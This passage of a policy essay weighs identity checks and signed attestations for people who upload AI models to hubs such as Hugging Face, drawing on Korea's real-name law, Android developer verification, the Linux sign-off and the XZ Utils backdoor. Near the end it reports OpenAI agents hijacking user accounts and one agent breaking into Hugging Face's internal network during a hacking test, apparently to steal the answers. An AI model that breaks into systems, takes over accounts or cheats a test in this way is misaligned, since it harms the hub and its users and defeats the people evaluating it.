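| Community group | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| University | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profit | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Individuals gained the most share between 2022 and 2023, after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which thousands of people adapted to particular styles and subjects. Their share has been level since 2024, while community groups, often online teams of volunteers, have grown fastest.

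We can't tell from these figures how many uploaders hide their legal names. "Individual user" means only that the account is personal. If we leave out downloads of models more than a year old, two such accounts, "Bingsu" and "lllyasviel", produced about 10% of downloads over the whole period, roughly a quarter of the individual share. The owner of "lllyasviel" created ControlNet, a popular method for steering image generators, and publishes papers about it under his own name. But the members of a community group may never have told anyone who they are. Longpre and colleagues did not look into whether uploaders had disclosed their identities, and they left out individual users' countries to protect those users' anonymity.

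Downloads also don't directly measure how often anyone runs a model, according to a version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* submitted to a journal. Still, people without a company or university behind them now supply a large part of what others download, and a check at upload would apply to many of them.

### What pseudonymous people have contributed

The best-known examples come from 2023 and concern how much text a language model can handle at once. Many models keep track of word order by rotating pairs of numbers. At position *m* in the text, pair number *i* turns by the angle *m* × *θᵢ*, where *θᵢ* = *b*^(−2*i*/*d*). The base *b* is usually 10,000, and *d* was 128 in Meta's first LLaMA models. Meta trained those models on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Longer texts produced angles that had not occurred in training, and the models' output broke down.

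In June 2023 somebody called "kaiokendev" published a simple remedy, which was to divide every position by a scale factor *s*. With *s* = 4, position 8,192 produces the angles that the model was trained on at position 2,048, and a little further training lets it use the longer text. Researchers at Meta published the same idea within days and cited kaiokendev's blog post as concurrent work.

Soon afterwards "bloc97" posted an improvement on Reddit. Dividing every position also squeezes neighbouring words together, which makes it harder for the model to tell them apart. Bloc97 instead raised the base to *b* × *s*^(*d*/(*d* − 2)), or about 40,900 when *s* is 4. The fastest pair then turns at the same speed as before, while the slowest turns at a quarter of its previous speed. This worked fairly well without further training. YaRN, a later method that built on it, credits bloc97's post.

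Other people became known for compressing models to fit on home computers. In 2023 an account called "TheBloke" published thousands of compressed versions, often soon after the original models came out. When the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced grants for open-source AI that August, it named TheBloke's owner but listed two other recipients, "oobabooga" and "Teknium", only by their handles.

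This is good evidence that pseudonymous people do useful work, but weaker evidence that a check on capable models would have prevented that work. Kaiokendev and bloc97 spread their ideas in posts, which no model hub controls, and they worked with models much less capable than the leading ones of the time. Meta's parallel discovery also suggests that the field would have lost little if kaiokendev had kept quiet. Compression is a more worrying case, because the product is the uploaded file itself and people most want compressed versions of the largest models.

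### Why people withhold their names

There seems to be no survey of uploaders' reasons, so it is hard to say which are common. Some are easy to identify.

- **Employers.** Many employment contracts restrict outside projects or give the company rights to what its staff invent.
- **Sensitive subjects.** Kaiokendev demonstrated the longer context with an adapter for adult fiction. Few people would want a future employer to find that under their legal name, and some subjects attract harassment.
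- **Governments.** Chinese developers train their models to avoid questions about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. The tools that remove refusals can remove those too, and somebody in China who publishes the result takes a risk that an American does not.
- **Names that don't match documents.** The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, points out that some developers don't use the name on their government identification, and that others have good reason to fear handing over personal information.
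- **Sanctions.** In October 2024 the Linux project removed about a dozen maintainers with Russian links from its official list, citing compliance requirements. An uploader from a sanctioned country could reasonably fear that a passport check would end in a ban.

An identity check can put off people who upload under a pseudonym because it takes effort, exposes their identity, or makes them fear liability for an honest mistake. These problems have different remedies. The effort is mostly a one-off, and a hub can reduce it with a better form. The exposure lasts as long as anybody keeps the records, and it matters even if the public never sees the name, because a hacker might steal the records or a government might demand them.

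Uploaders fear liability when they have to provide both their identity and an attestation. If a rerun gives a low result by chance, an honest uploader is easier to penalise when the hub has their name. A company can absorb that risk, but someone who earns nothing from a model would be sensible not to publish it.

### South Korea's real-name law

South Korea provides the best measurements of what happens when people must identify themselves to a website. From July 2007, a law required websites with more than 300,000 visitors a day to verify users' identities before letting them post. The law followed a series of celebrity suicides that many blamed on malicious comments (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). In 2009 the threshold fell to 100,000 visitors, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153.

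Under the law, most sites used a credit-rating agency to check a person's name against an official number, such as the resident registration number. Users could still post under a nickname, so the sites resembled a hub that knows an uploader's identity but doesn't publish it.

*Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, by Cho and Kim, compares two political forums before and after the law took effect, using the same months of 2006 as a control. One forum displayed nicknames, and the other had always displayed real names. On the nickname forum, the share of posts with swear words fell from 5.2% to 3.7% in the first 60 days, whereas it had risen from 6.0% to 6.7% a year earlier. The real-name forum hardly changed, which supports the idea that the law caused the drop.

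On the nickname forum, the average number of posts fell from 462 to 388 a day, or 16%, over the first three weeks, while the number of people posting fell only from 122 to 117. Over six months both numbers rose, probably because of political events. Cho and Kim conclude that the law had no lasting effect on participation.

The paper's own figures suggest that the law may have driven some people away. Of the 2,545 people who posted on the nickname forum in the month before the law, 31.2% posted again the following month, compared with 37.4% of 1,509 people a year earlier. The gap is about four standard errors, too large to be chance, though political news could explain some of it. On the real-name forum, the share who returned went up. The total held steady, possibly because newcomers replaced the people who left. Those who stayed away were mainly people who had posted only once, while heavy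 users came back more often than before. A hobbyist who uploads a model now and then is more like the people who posted once than the heavy users.

These results probably understate the effect of a hub's first identity check. Most large Korean sites already verified people when they signed up, so existing users had nothing new to fill in, and any change in their behaviour came from the sense that somebody could trace them. On the other hand, somebody who has spent weeks on a model is less likely to be put off by a ten-minute check than somebody writing a one-minute comment.

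Other studies disagree about the details. Woo, Nah and Choi (2010) found fewer posts, fewer replies and more deletions on a well-known portal after the law. Slander and swearing decreased in replies but not in posts. Cho and Kim object that this study used a small sample and covered only ten days before and ten days after the law. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet* reports a clear short-term drop in comments on the portal Daum, and apparently a long-term decline. Poynter (2012) cites a report that the government's own study found only a 0.9% reduction in malicious comments, but doesn't make clear whether that means percentage points.

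Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, studied comments on 26 news sites during the election campaign of April 2012. The government had announced that it would repeal the law requiring identity checks, and some sites had stopped checking. Comments on sites that still verified users were no less abusive, and may have been more so. Cho and Kwon treat the sites' choices as random, but sites with unruly commenters had more reason to keep checking, which would make the checks look useless even if they reduced abuse. They also found less abuse from people who chose to log in with a social media account, though polite people may be more likely to do so.

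The studies point to a modest loss of participation and a small, uneven reduction in abuse. Swearing is a poor stand-in for publishing a dangerous model, though, because people often swear on impulse, while removing a model's safeguards takes planning.

In July 2011 hackers reportedly stole the personal details of 35 million people from SK Communications in South Korea, a country of about 50 million. Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* notes that the real-name law made the breach worse because the company held real names. A breach at a hub that checked only a few thousand uploaders would expose far fewer records, but a hostile government might be more interested in those uploaders than in ordinary commenters.

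In August 2012 the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck the law down, mainly on free-speech grounds. In its decision, *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5*, the court found no evidence that defamatory posts had fallen significantly, even in research the regulator had submitted. It said users were moving to foreign sites but gave no figures. It also reasoned that people who don't know exactly what is forbidden will keep quiet for fear of liability if they have to give their names.

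Two of the court's points concern details that a hub could easily get wrong. Sites had to keep identity records until six months after a post came down, so they had to keep them indefinitely if the post stayed up. The usual check depended on a resident registration number, which shut out foreigners and many Koreans abroad. A hub would repeat these mistakes if it kept an uploader's passport details for as long as the model was online, or if it accepted only certain countries' documents.

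After that ruling, the court still upheld identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

### Android developer verification

Google's rules for Android apps are closer to what a hub would do, because they apply to people who publish software. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity before anyone could install their apps on certified Android devices, which include most phones sold with Google's own apps. The rule also covers apps installed from outside Google's store ("sideloading"). Google's *Android developer verification timeline* states that the aim is partly to "remove the cover of anonymity from bad actors".

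Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, says that to register, developers must pay a fee, accept Google's terms, and provide government identification, evidence of their app-signing key, and a list of all their app identifiers.

F-Droid, a non-profit store for free and open-source apps, has been the most prominent critic. It reviews apps to keep out advertising and trackers, but many of its developers are volunteers who have no contract with it. *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree* (Ticong, 2025) reports F-Droid's warning that the rule could end the project. F-Droid doesn't object to checks themselves, and its September 2025 statement contrasts its own vetting of apps with commercial stores, where it says spyware and scams are common. The Electronic Frontier Foundation similarly asks why Google needs a driving licence to judge whether an app is safe. This criticism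 is only partly right, because although a licence can't show that an app is safe, it can make it harder for a banned developer to come back under another name.

Google left two ways around the full check. According to its *Android developer verification* page, students, teachers and hobbyists can share apps with up to 20 devices without government identification or a fee. Users can also install unregistered apps through an "advanced flow" that Google deliberately made slower. Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Android's sideloading freedom is about to get a lot more complicated worldwide* that this flow includes a 24-hour wait.

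Android's developer verification rule took effect on September 30, 2026, in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, at first for apps from participating stores (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Google plans to extend it worldwide from January 2027 and to cover every source of apps (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*).

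F-Droid has not closed. Days before the rule took effect, it announced its biggest update in ten years (Mehta, 2026, *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*). But the rule has applied for only two months in four countries, which is too little to judge its effect, and the worldwide rule hasn't started.

Google's *Android developer verification: Building a safer ecosystem together* says developers have registered millions of apps since March 2026, and that these apps account for nearly all installations from Google's store and a large majority of those from elsewhere. Installations mostly go to popular apps, so a thousand volunteers whose apps have 50 users each could give up without visibly changing these shares. Google does not appear to have published how many developers left, or how much malware the verification rule has stopped.

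A model hub could copy Google's exemptions only in part. The 24-hour wait protects phone owners when a scammer is pressing them to install something. It would hardly deter someone who wants a model without safeguards, and the people that model puts at risk would never see the warning. A 20-device limit would do little to contain model weights, since any of the 20 recipients could upload them elsewhere. The limit might still suit students who share unfinished work.

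### The Linux sign-off

The Linux kernel has long used a form of attestation that requires no identity documents. Each code contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line with a name and email address. By adding it, they agree to the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states, among other things, that they wrote the code, or part of it, and have the right to submit it. DeVault's *On "real name" policies* (2023) explains that projects usually justify requiring real names by the need to establish where code came from for copyright purposes.

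Until 2023, the Linux kernel's instructions required contributors to use their real names, with the note "sorry, no pseudonyms or anonymous contributions". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, then changed the requirement to "a known identity", which rules out only anonymous contributions. He wrote in his note on the change that the wording shouldn't "scare away people who go by preferred naming". A ban on pseudonyms remained elsewhere in the documentation until Askar (2025) removed it in *Fix conflicting contributor identity info*. In *SubmittingPatches*, carlson proposed similar wording for Git, which most programmers use to track changes in their code.

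Štetiar (2024), in *here we are again*, quotes the Linux Foundation's explanation that a contributor's name must be one "that can be used to identify someone" if a contribution causes a problem. It need not be the name on a passport. Štetiar was writing to the developers of OpenWrt, software for internet routers, who were arguing over whether to follow the Linux kernel's policy. One of them, whom Paul D quotes, complained that the phrase was very vague and asked, "Known to whom, and to what degree?"

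On the kernel's mailing lists, maintainers get to know contributors by reviewing their work, often over years. A hub that publishes thousands of models a day doesn't know its uploaders this way, so it would have to define a known identity by something it can measure, such as the age of the account, earlier models that passed their tests, or a contact address that somebody answers.

The Linux change is weak evidence about whether name rules drive people away. Nobody seems to have measured whether more people contributed afterwards, and the old rule was partly a formality. A message on the kernel's mailing list mentions two people who had 25 patches accepted under aliases while the rule still applied. The sign-off does show that a large and important project can run for years on signed statements without checking anyone's identity. But a false sign-off mainly creates a copyright problem, and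 the project can remove the code from later versions.

### Would a high threshold spare hobbyists?

Supporters of identity checks can fairly reply that the checks would not affect most hobbyists. The median model downloaded in 2025 had about 406 million weights, according to Longpre and colleagues, though a few very large models raised the average to 20.8 billion. If a hub set its threshold at tens of billions of weights, as NIST does in its draft guidelines, most downloads would be of models that needed no check. A threshold based on training compute would exempt nearly every individual, because few can afford to train a large model.

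The reply fails once the rule also covers derivatives, which it must do to address models whose safeguards have been removed. Suppose a hub has 40 capable original models, each with 250 derivatives. The figures in the table are invented, including the assumptions that 60% of derivatives are exact copies or routine compressions and that 70% of the rest refuse harmful requests as reliably as their parent model.

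| Whose uploader needs an identity check | Uploads covered |
|---|---|
| Original capable models only | 40 |
| Those and all their derivatives | 10,040 |
| As above, except copies and compressions that the hub can reproduce | 4,040 |
| As above, except derivatives that pass the hub's refusal test | 1,240 |

Even the broadest rule would cover only about one in 300 of the 3 million models on Hugging Face. But it would require checks on 250 times as many uploads as a rule covering only original models, most of them by individuals.

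The exemptions matter more than the threshold. A matching hash proves that an uploader has only copied a capable model. If the uploader has compressed it with a standard tool, the hub can often repeat the compression and compare the files, or offer to do the compression itself. People who continue TheBloke's kind of work would then rarely need to prove their identity. The exemption still carries some risk because compression can weaken refusals, so the hub should test the result.

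Identity checks would give large repackagers little trouble, because each would need to verify itself only once. Longpre and colleagues found that three group accounts, "lmstudio-community", "comfy" and "mlx-community", which mostly convert models into more convenient formats, accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year. The burden would fall on the many small uploaders who fine-tune or merge a capable model for their own purposes.

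The refusal test burdens them too. A fine-tuner who accidentally weakened the safeguards would be among the 1,240 and have to identify himself or fix the model. Offering that choice seems reasonable, as long as failing the test isn't treated as an offence.

The hub's threshold would need regular review, like Egan and Heim's cloud threshold. If it stayed fixed while training got cheaper, the duty would extend to hobbyists, whom the threshold was meant to exempt.

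Somebody in China who removes political refusals from a model, or an engineer whose employer forbids side projects, has plenty to hide and may mean no harm. This makes it hard to accept some supporters' argument that honest people have nothing to hide, so those who leave are no loss. A check could drive away harmless uploaders while a criminal group got through with a bought account. How often each would happen on a hub is unknown, and the Korean studies suggest only that a modest share of occasional contributors might stop.

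### The trusted pseudonym behind XZ Utils

The strongest case against relying on pseudonyms is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that comes with most Linux systems. In late 2021 an account named "Jia Tan" began sending the project useful patches. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, pressed the overworked maintainer to accept help, and Jia Tan gradually gained the power to publish new versions. In February and March 2024 Jia Tan released two versions with a hidden backdoor that would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on affected machines over the internet.

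Nobody has publicly established who was behind the Jia Tan account. Jia Tan spent more than two years building a reputation in order to sacrifice it for an attack, which weakens the argument that a long-held pseudonym keeps people honest because they have a reputation to lose. A hub that let uploaders skip its tests after enough years of good behaviour would invite the same kind of attack.

It is less clear that an identity check would have helped. "Jia Tan" looks like an ordinary legal name, so it would not have raised suspicion under the kernel's old ban on pseudonyms. A document check would have been harder to pass, but a group that could spend two years on the deception could probably have bought or stolen an identity, as the North Korean IT workers did. Investigators would at least have had a document to start from.

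Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils before the affected versions had reached most stable Linux systems. He didn't need to know who Jia Tan was, because he could take the software apart on his own computer.

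## Can an uploader be held to account without a public legal name?

An uploader can be held to account for most purposes without a public legal name. This involves three tasks, and only the third needs a legal name. The hub has to link his new models to his old ones, so that his record follows him, and it has to keep out people it has banned. A court or regulator may also have to find him to collect a fine or damages. In the deterrence condition, linking uploads and enforcing bans raise *A*, how much an uploader loses if his account is closed, while finding him raises *r*, the chance that a penalty reaches him.

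Suppose an uploader who calls himself "greywren" fine-tunes a capable model and certifies that it refuses 95% of harmful requests. The hub reruns his test, gets 40%, investigates, and concludes that he made up the figure. It bans him. A week later he tries to register as "northlight" with another model. The table shows what the hub could do about him under six designs, assuming each works as intended.

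| Design | Links his uploads | Keeps him out after a ban | Lets a court reach him |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hub knows his name but doesn't show it | Yes | Yes, if it remembers whom it banned | Yes |
| A third party holds his name (escrow) | Yes | Yes, if he gets only one reference number | Yes, by court order |
| A lasting pseudonym with a signing key | Yes, while he keeps using it | No | No |
| A sponsor vouches for him | Yes | Only if other sponsors know about the ban | Through the sponsor |
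| A credential proves he is a unique person | Yes, within one hub | Mostly | No |
| A credential proves where he lives | No | No | No |

### A name that only the hub knows

In the simplest design, the uploader greywren shows the hub his passport, and the public sees only his nickname. Large South Korean websites worked roughly this way under the real-name law. If greywren is banned and comes back as northlight, the hub asks for a passport again and finds that it has already banned him.

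The hub has to keep something from the first check to do this, but it could keep only a code calculated from the passport number and delete the rest, including the scan. An ordinary hash would give little protection, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values and a thief with a good graphics chip could hash them all in seconds. The hub would have to mix a secret key into the calculation and store that key separately. A renewed passport often has a new number, so a second code based on the uploader's name and date of birth would help, though it would sometimes match an innocent stranger.

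A victim in the United States can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the hub to identify the uploader. Many courts first require some evidence that the claim has merit. But nothing technical stops the hub from revealing the name without an order, so uploaders have to trust its staff and its security.

### Escrow

With an escrowed identity, the hub never learns the name. No hub appears to offer this to uploaders, but it could work as follows:

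1. Greywren shows his passport to an escrow agent, such as a notary or a non-profit set up for the purpose.
2. The agent files his name under a reference number and gives him a signed copy of the number.
3. He passes the number to the hub, which checks the agent's signature and attaches the number to his account.
4. If somebody sues him, the court orders the hub to supply the number and the agent to supply the name.

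The hub doesn't know greywren's legal name, and the agent has a list of legal names but no record of what those people published. When he returns as northlight, the agent recognises him and issues the same number, which the hub has banned. If the agent issued a new number at every visit, he could come back as often as he liked. He could also get a new number from a second agent if the hub accepted more than one.

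The agent might still open its files improperly. To prevent this, it can encrypt each name, divide the decryption key among three trustees, and delete its own copies of the name and the key. If the key is a number *s*, the agent picks a random number *a* and gives the trustees *s* + *a*, *s* + 2*a* and *s* + 3*a*. Any two trustees can work out *s*; the first two, for example, can calculate 2(*s* + *a*) − (*s* + 2*a*) = *s*. One trustee alone learns nothing about *s*, because every possible *s* fits that trustee's share for some value of *a*. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes this exactly true.) If the trustees were in three countries, a government that could compel only one of them could not open the record. But a legitimate investigation would take longer, and if two trustees lost their shares, nobody could recover the name.

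After deleting greywren's name, the agent still needs a way to recognise him, such as the coded passport number a hub might use. It would also need clear rules about when to open a record. A rule such as "when the law requires it" would cover a police request in any country where the agent does business. A narrower rule might require a court to find that the attestation was probably false and that the uploader probably knew it. This would make someone whose only offence was removing a model's political refusals much safer.

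### A pseudonym with a key

Greywren could instead create a pair of signing keys, register the public one with the hub without showing a passport, and sign every upload with the private one. Anyone could then confirm that the same key signed all his models, even if he moved to another hub. Sigstore, by contrast, ties each signature to an email account and uses a new key every time.

After the ban, he makes a new pair of keys in under a second and registers as northlight. A signature can prove that two models come from the same person, but only if he wants to prove it. The hub can discourage fresh starts by asking new accounts for a deposit or limiting how many models they publish, although honest newcomers would face the same restrictions. The XZ Utils backdoor is a reason to keep testing capable models from old accounts too.

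A court would have only what the hub happens to log, such as internet addresses. That may be enough to find somebody careless.

A thief can also steal an uploader's reputation by taking over the account. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that AI agents from OpenAI took over two Hugging Face users' accounts in May 2026. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the independent researcher who discovered this, found that the agents had used the accounts to send unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for weaknesses. If the agents had uploaded a model with a false attestation, the accounts' owners would have taken the blame. Keeping the signing key on a separate physical device reduces this risk, because a thief who gets into the account still can't sign. The owner then needs a backup key, because losing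 the only key would also mean losing the reputation tied to it.

### Somebody who vouches

If a university sponsors the pseudonymous uploader greywren, the hub doesn't need his legal name. The university pays if his attestation is false, and it can recover the money from him if their contract allows it.

The university will presumably not vouch for northlight, but another sponsor might, unless the hub requires sponsors to check new applicants against a shared list of banned people. Somebody would have to protect that list, because it would contain identity records.

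Existing users could also vouch for new ones without accepting any liability. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, call this a "web of trust". They think it can give good evidence that somebody is real but can't easily show that he doesn't already have an account, because one person can belong to several social circles. Greywren might know one group of people who fine-tune language models and another who make image models, and each group could honestly vouch for him under a different name.

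### Proving that you are one person, and nothing else

Adler and colleagues mainly propose the personhood credential, a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. They had in mind fake accounts run by AI, not model uploads. Their definition requires that an issuer gives each person at most one credential, and that nobody can trace its use or link the holder's accounts on different services, even if the issuer and the services work together.

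The issuer first checks that the applicant has not had a credential before. It could rely on an identity document, a biometric measurement such as an iris scan, or a web of trust. If greywren goes to a government office with his passport, the office checks whether it has already issued a credential for that passport. If not, his phone creates a private key, *k*, and a matching public key. The private key stays on the phone, and the office adds the public key to a list of valid ones. The office records that he has used his passport, but not which key on the list is his.

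To open an account, the uploader uses his phone to send the hub a zero-knowledge proof that he has a private key matching one of the public keys on the list. The hub learns that he has such a key, but not which public key it matches.

On its own, this proof would let him open a hundred accounts. His phone therefore also sends a code, known as a nullifier:

*N* = *H*(*k*, name of the hub)

*H* is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The proof also covers the code, so he can't invent one. The same key and the same hub always give the same code. When greywren comes back as northlight, the hub receives a code it has banned and turns him away without knowing his name, face or nationality.

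Another hub would receive a different code, so two hubs cannot tell that they have the same user. This protects honest people, but if Hugging Face banned greywren, greywren could still upload to ModelScope. If the hubs agreed to put one shared name into the formula, they could enforce each other's bans, but they could also link every user's accounts across the hubs.

He would have other ways back in:

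- **A second issuer.** Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that none becomes too powerful. A hub that accepted three would give greywren three chances. If it detected one lie in five, he would get away with four on average before each ban, or twelve altogether.
- **A replacement.** People lose their phones, so issuers have to replace credentials. If the new one has a new key, it produces a new code and the old ban no longer works. The issuer could prevent this by keeping a copy of every key, but it could then calculate each holder's code for any hub and find his accounts.
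- **Somebody else's credential.** He could steal one or pay a stranger for it. Adler and colleagues suggest making holders prove regularly that they are still the original owner, or letting credentials expire quickly. Quick expiry has the same drawback as replacement if each renewal brings a new key.

Somebody with a single dangerous model needs none of these tricks, because one credential is enough.

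A personhood credential also doesn't identify anyone for a court to punish. Adler and colleagues accept this when they discuss people whose AI agents cause harm. A victim can sue only someone who can be identified, which the credential "alone does not achieve".

A similar credential could prove that the holder lives in a particular country. The hub would then know which country's laws probably apply. The credential might also help with sanctions against a whole country, but not with sanctions against named people. It would not stop greywren, because millions of other residents could give the same proof.

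A hub could combine a personhood credential with escrow. Greywren would give the hub his code, his name encrypted so that only the trustees could read it, and a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted name matches the one on his passport. The hub could then link his uploads and keep him out after a ban, and a court could still get his name from the trustees. This would no longer be a personhood credential in Adler and colleagues' sense, because the trustees could trace him. It would also be more complicated than anything a hub now runs, and could fail in ways its designers did not foresee.

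Some objections apply even if the cryptography works perfectly. Adler and colleagues note that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and that a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. People may also keep quiet because they don't believe the promise of anonymity. An issuer could create false credentials for its own use, which is a particular worry when the issuer is a government, because it could give its own hackers as many as they wanted.

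### Are EU identity wallets ready?

The EU is building a digital identity wallet that could eventually issue such proofs to hundreds of millions of people. The wallet is a phone app that stores documents such as identity cards and driving licences and lets people prove facts from them. Using it is voluntary and generally free, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's information-system authority (RIA).

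Wallets are not generally available in December 2026. Every member state is supposed to offer one by December 24, but only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official, expects practically no country to meet the deadline. The European Commission is still working on the requirements for certifying wallets. GDPR Local's *EU Digital Identity Wallet* lists France, Italy and Austria as having live wallets or advanced pilots. The counts probably differ because a working app is not the same as a certified wallet. Either way, a hub could not yet rely on wallets for its European uploaders, and would need another method for everyone outside the EU.

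The 2024 regulation that created the wallets requires them to let people create pseudonyms and store them on their own device. It also bars a service that accepts wallets from refusing a pseudonym unless EU or national law requires the service to identify the user. A hub that accepted wallets and checked identities on its own initiative would therefore seem to have to accept greywren's pseudonym. If a law required the check, he would lose that protection.

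The right to use a pseudonym doesn't limit a person to one. If greywren can create a second pseudonym for the same hub, he can return after a ban. To prevent this, the hub would also need the wallet to supply something like a nullifier.

The privacy of the finished wallets is also uncertain. According to GDPR Local, the digital-rights groups EDRi and epicenter.works argue that the draft rules for implementing the law weaken its protections for pseudonyms and against tracking, and add compulsory facial checks that the law did not include. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports similar warnings that the wallets could make Europeans easier to track. The Commission could still change the draft rules.

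### The break-in at Hugging Face

For a court to reach greywren, somebody has to keep a record of his name, and an intruder may steal that record. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. The company published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16. It said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the passwords and keys its services use. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer data.

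Hugging Face gave more detail on July 27 in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agent was taking an OpenAI test of its hacking ability and apparently broke in to steal the answers. It entered through two weaknesses in the way the site processed datasets, then moved into the company's internal network and the systems that hold its source code. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions over four and a half days.

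| | What Hugging Face reported |
|---|---|
| Reached | Internal datasets; passwords and keys; the internal network and source-code systems |
| Customer content reached | Five datasets that seemed to be connected with the hacking test |
| Customer records read | Only technical data about searches of datasets |
| Not affected | All other public models, datasets, Spaces and packages |

Hugging Face reported no theft of uploaders' names or identity documents. This is only modestly reassuring, because the company does not routinely ask uploaders for a passport, so it probably had few documents to steal, and the intruder was looking for test answers. If the company had kept passport scans on the same network, a thief with the same access who wanted them might well have found them. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* describes an earlier breach at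 the company, in which an intruder may have obtained passwords and keys belonging to users' Spaces.

A hub can limit the damage by deleting documents soon after it has checked them. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year (an invented figure) that somebody steals its identity records. A passport scan kept for ten years then has a 26% chance of being stolen at least once. If the hub deletes the scan after 90 days, the chance is under 1%. But somebody may discover greywren's lie, or suffer from it, three years after the upload, when the scan is gone. Escrow with several trustees handles this better than a short deadline, because the encrypted name can be kept for years and a thief who steals only one share of the key can't read it.

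### Governments, employees and new owners

A government can order whoever holds the record of an uploader's name to hand it over. A hub can't hand over a name it never had, but it may still have internet addresses, email addresses and upload times. Adler and colleagues warn that their credentials don't prevent this kind of tracking, and that websites can sometimes recognise people by their browsers. They add that a government that issues credentials might force services to give it their records, and argue that a fully private system would have to withstand this.

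Hub employees could also misuse identity records, for example by looking up a critic or selling an uploader's name to the company whose model the uploader modified. The hub could require two people to approve every search of these records and have an outside auditor review the search log. If an escrow agent held the names instead, it would need the same controls, because its employees could misuse them too.

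The hub may also be sold. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, any identity records Hugging Face holds would probably come under Nvidia's control. A developer who trusted a smaller company with his passport might not want a chipmaker that also develops AI models to have it. A hub could promise in its terms that any buyer must either follow the old privacy rules or delete the records.

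For some people, even a careful escrow agent is too risky. Somebody in China who removes a model's political refusals may reasonably want no record of his name anywhere. A hub could let him publish with only a signing key if the hub's own test shows that the model still refuses to help with weapons and cyberattacks. A legal penalty would add little in his case, because the hub would not be relying on his word.

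## May a government require attestations and identity checks?

The First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, doesn't prevent Hugging Face from asking uploaders for their names and a signed statement, because Hugging Face is a private company and the amendment limits only the government. The amendment becomes relevant if a law requires model hubs to ask or officials pressure them to. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf.

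No court appears to have ruled on such a law for AI models, so the best guides are cases about encryption software, leaflets, pregnancy clinics, charities and pornography. They suggest that Congress could probably require a small group of uploaders to give their names confidentially and make some factual statements. It would have much more trouble requiring everyone to publish under their legal names or wait for official approval.

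### Are weights speech?

If weights aren't speech, the government can register the people who publish them much as it registers cars. The 1990s court cases that supporters of open models often cite as holding that "code is speech" don't clearly settle whether weights are speech.

In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program online. In 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favour. It reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so the licence was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. But the full court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* never became binding precedent.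 The panel had also left open whether its reasoning covered object code, the version of a program that machines run and people can hardly read.

Two other appeals courts issued firmer but narrower rulings. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code but allowed the government to regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down because the law was aimed at the program's function. Courts review such laws under intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a law serve an important interest and not restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

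Weights are a harder case than source code because nobody can read them. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine, whereas people use source code to communicate. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) also argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay on the legal site Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models have "a clear claim" to count as pure speech because they are models of expressive activity.

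Much of the academic dispute concerns a model's outputs rather than its weights. *AI + 1A* (2026), from the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the First Amendment protects outputs because Americans have a right to receive information from any source, and because developers make expressive choices about training data and guardrails. The law professor Peter Salib replies that there is no protected speech without a protected speaker. He accepts that regulating the tools people speak with, such as loudspeakers, burdens speech indirectly, and that courts then apply a less demanding test. On that view, publishing weights would still get some protection even if the weights themselves were not speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also accepts that weights may have "some" First Amendment dimension, but expects safety laws to survive in general.

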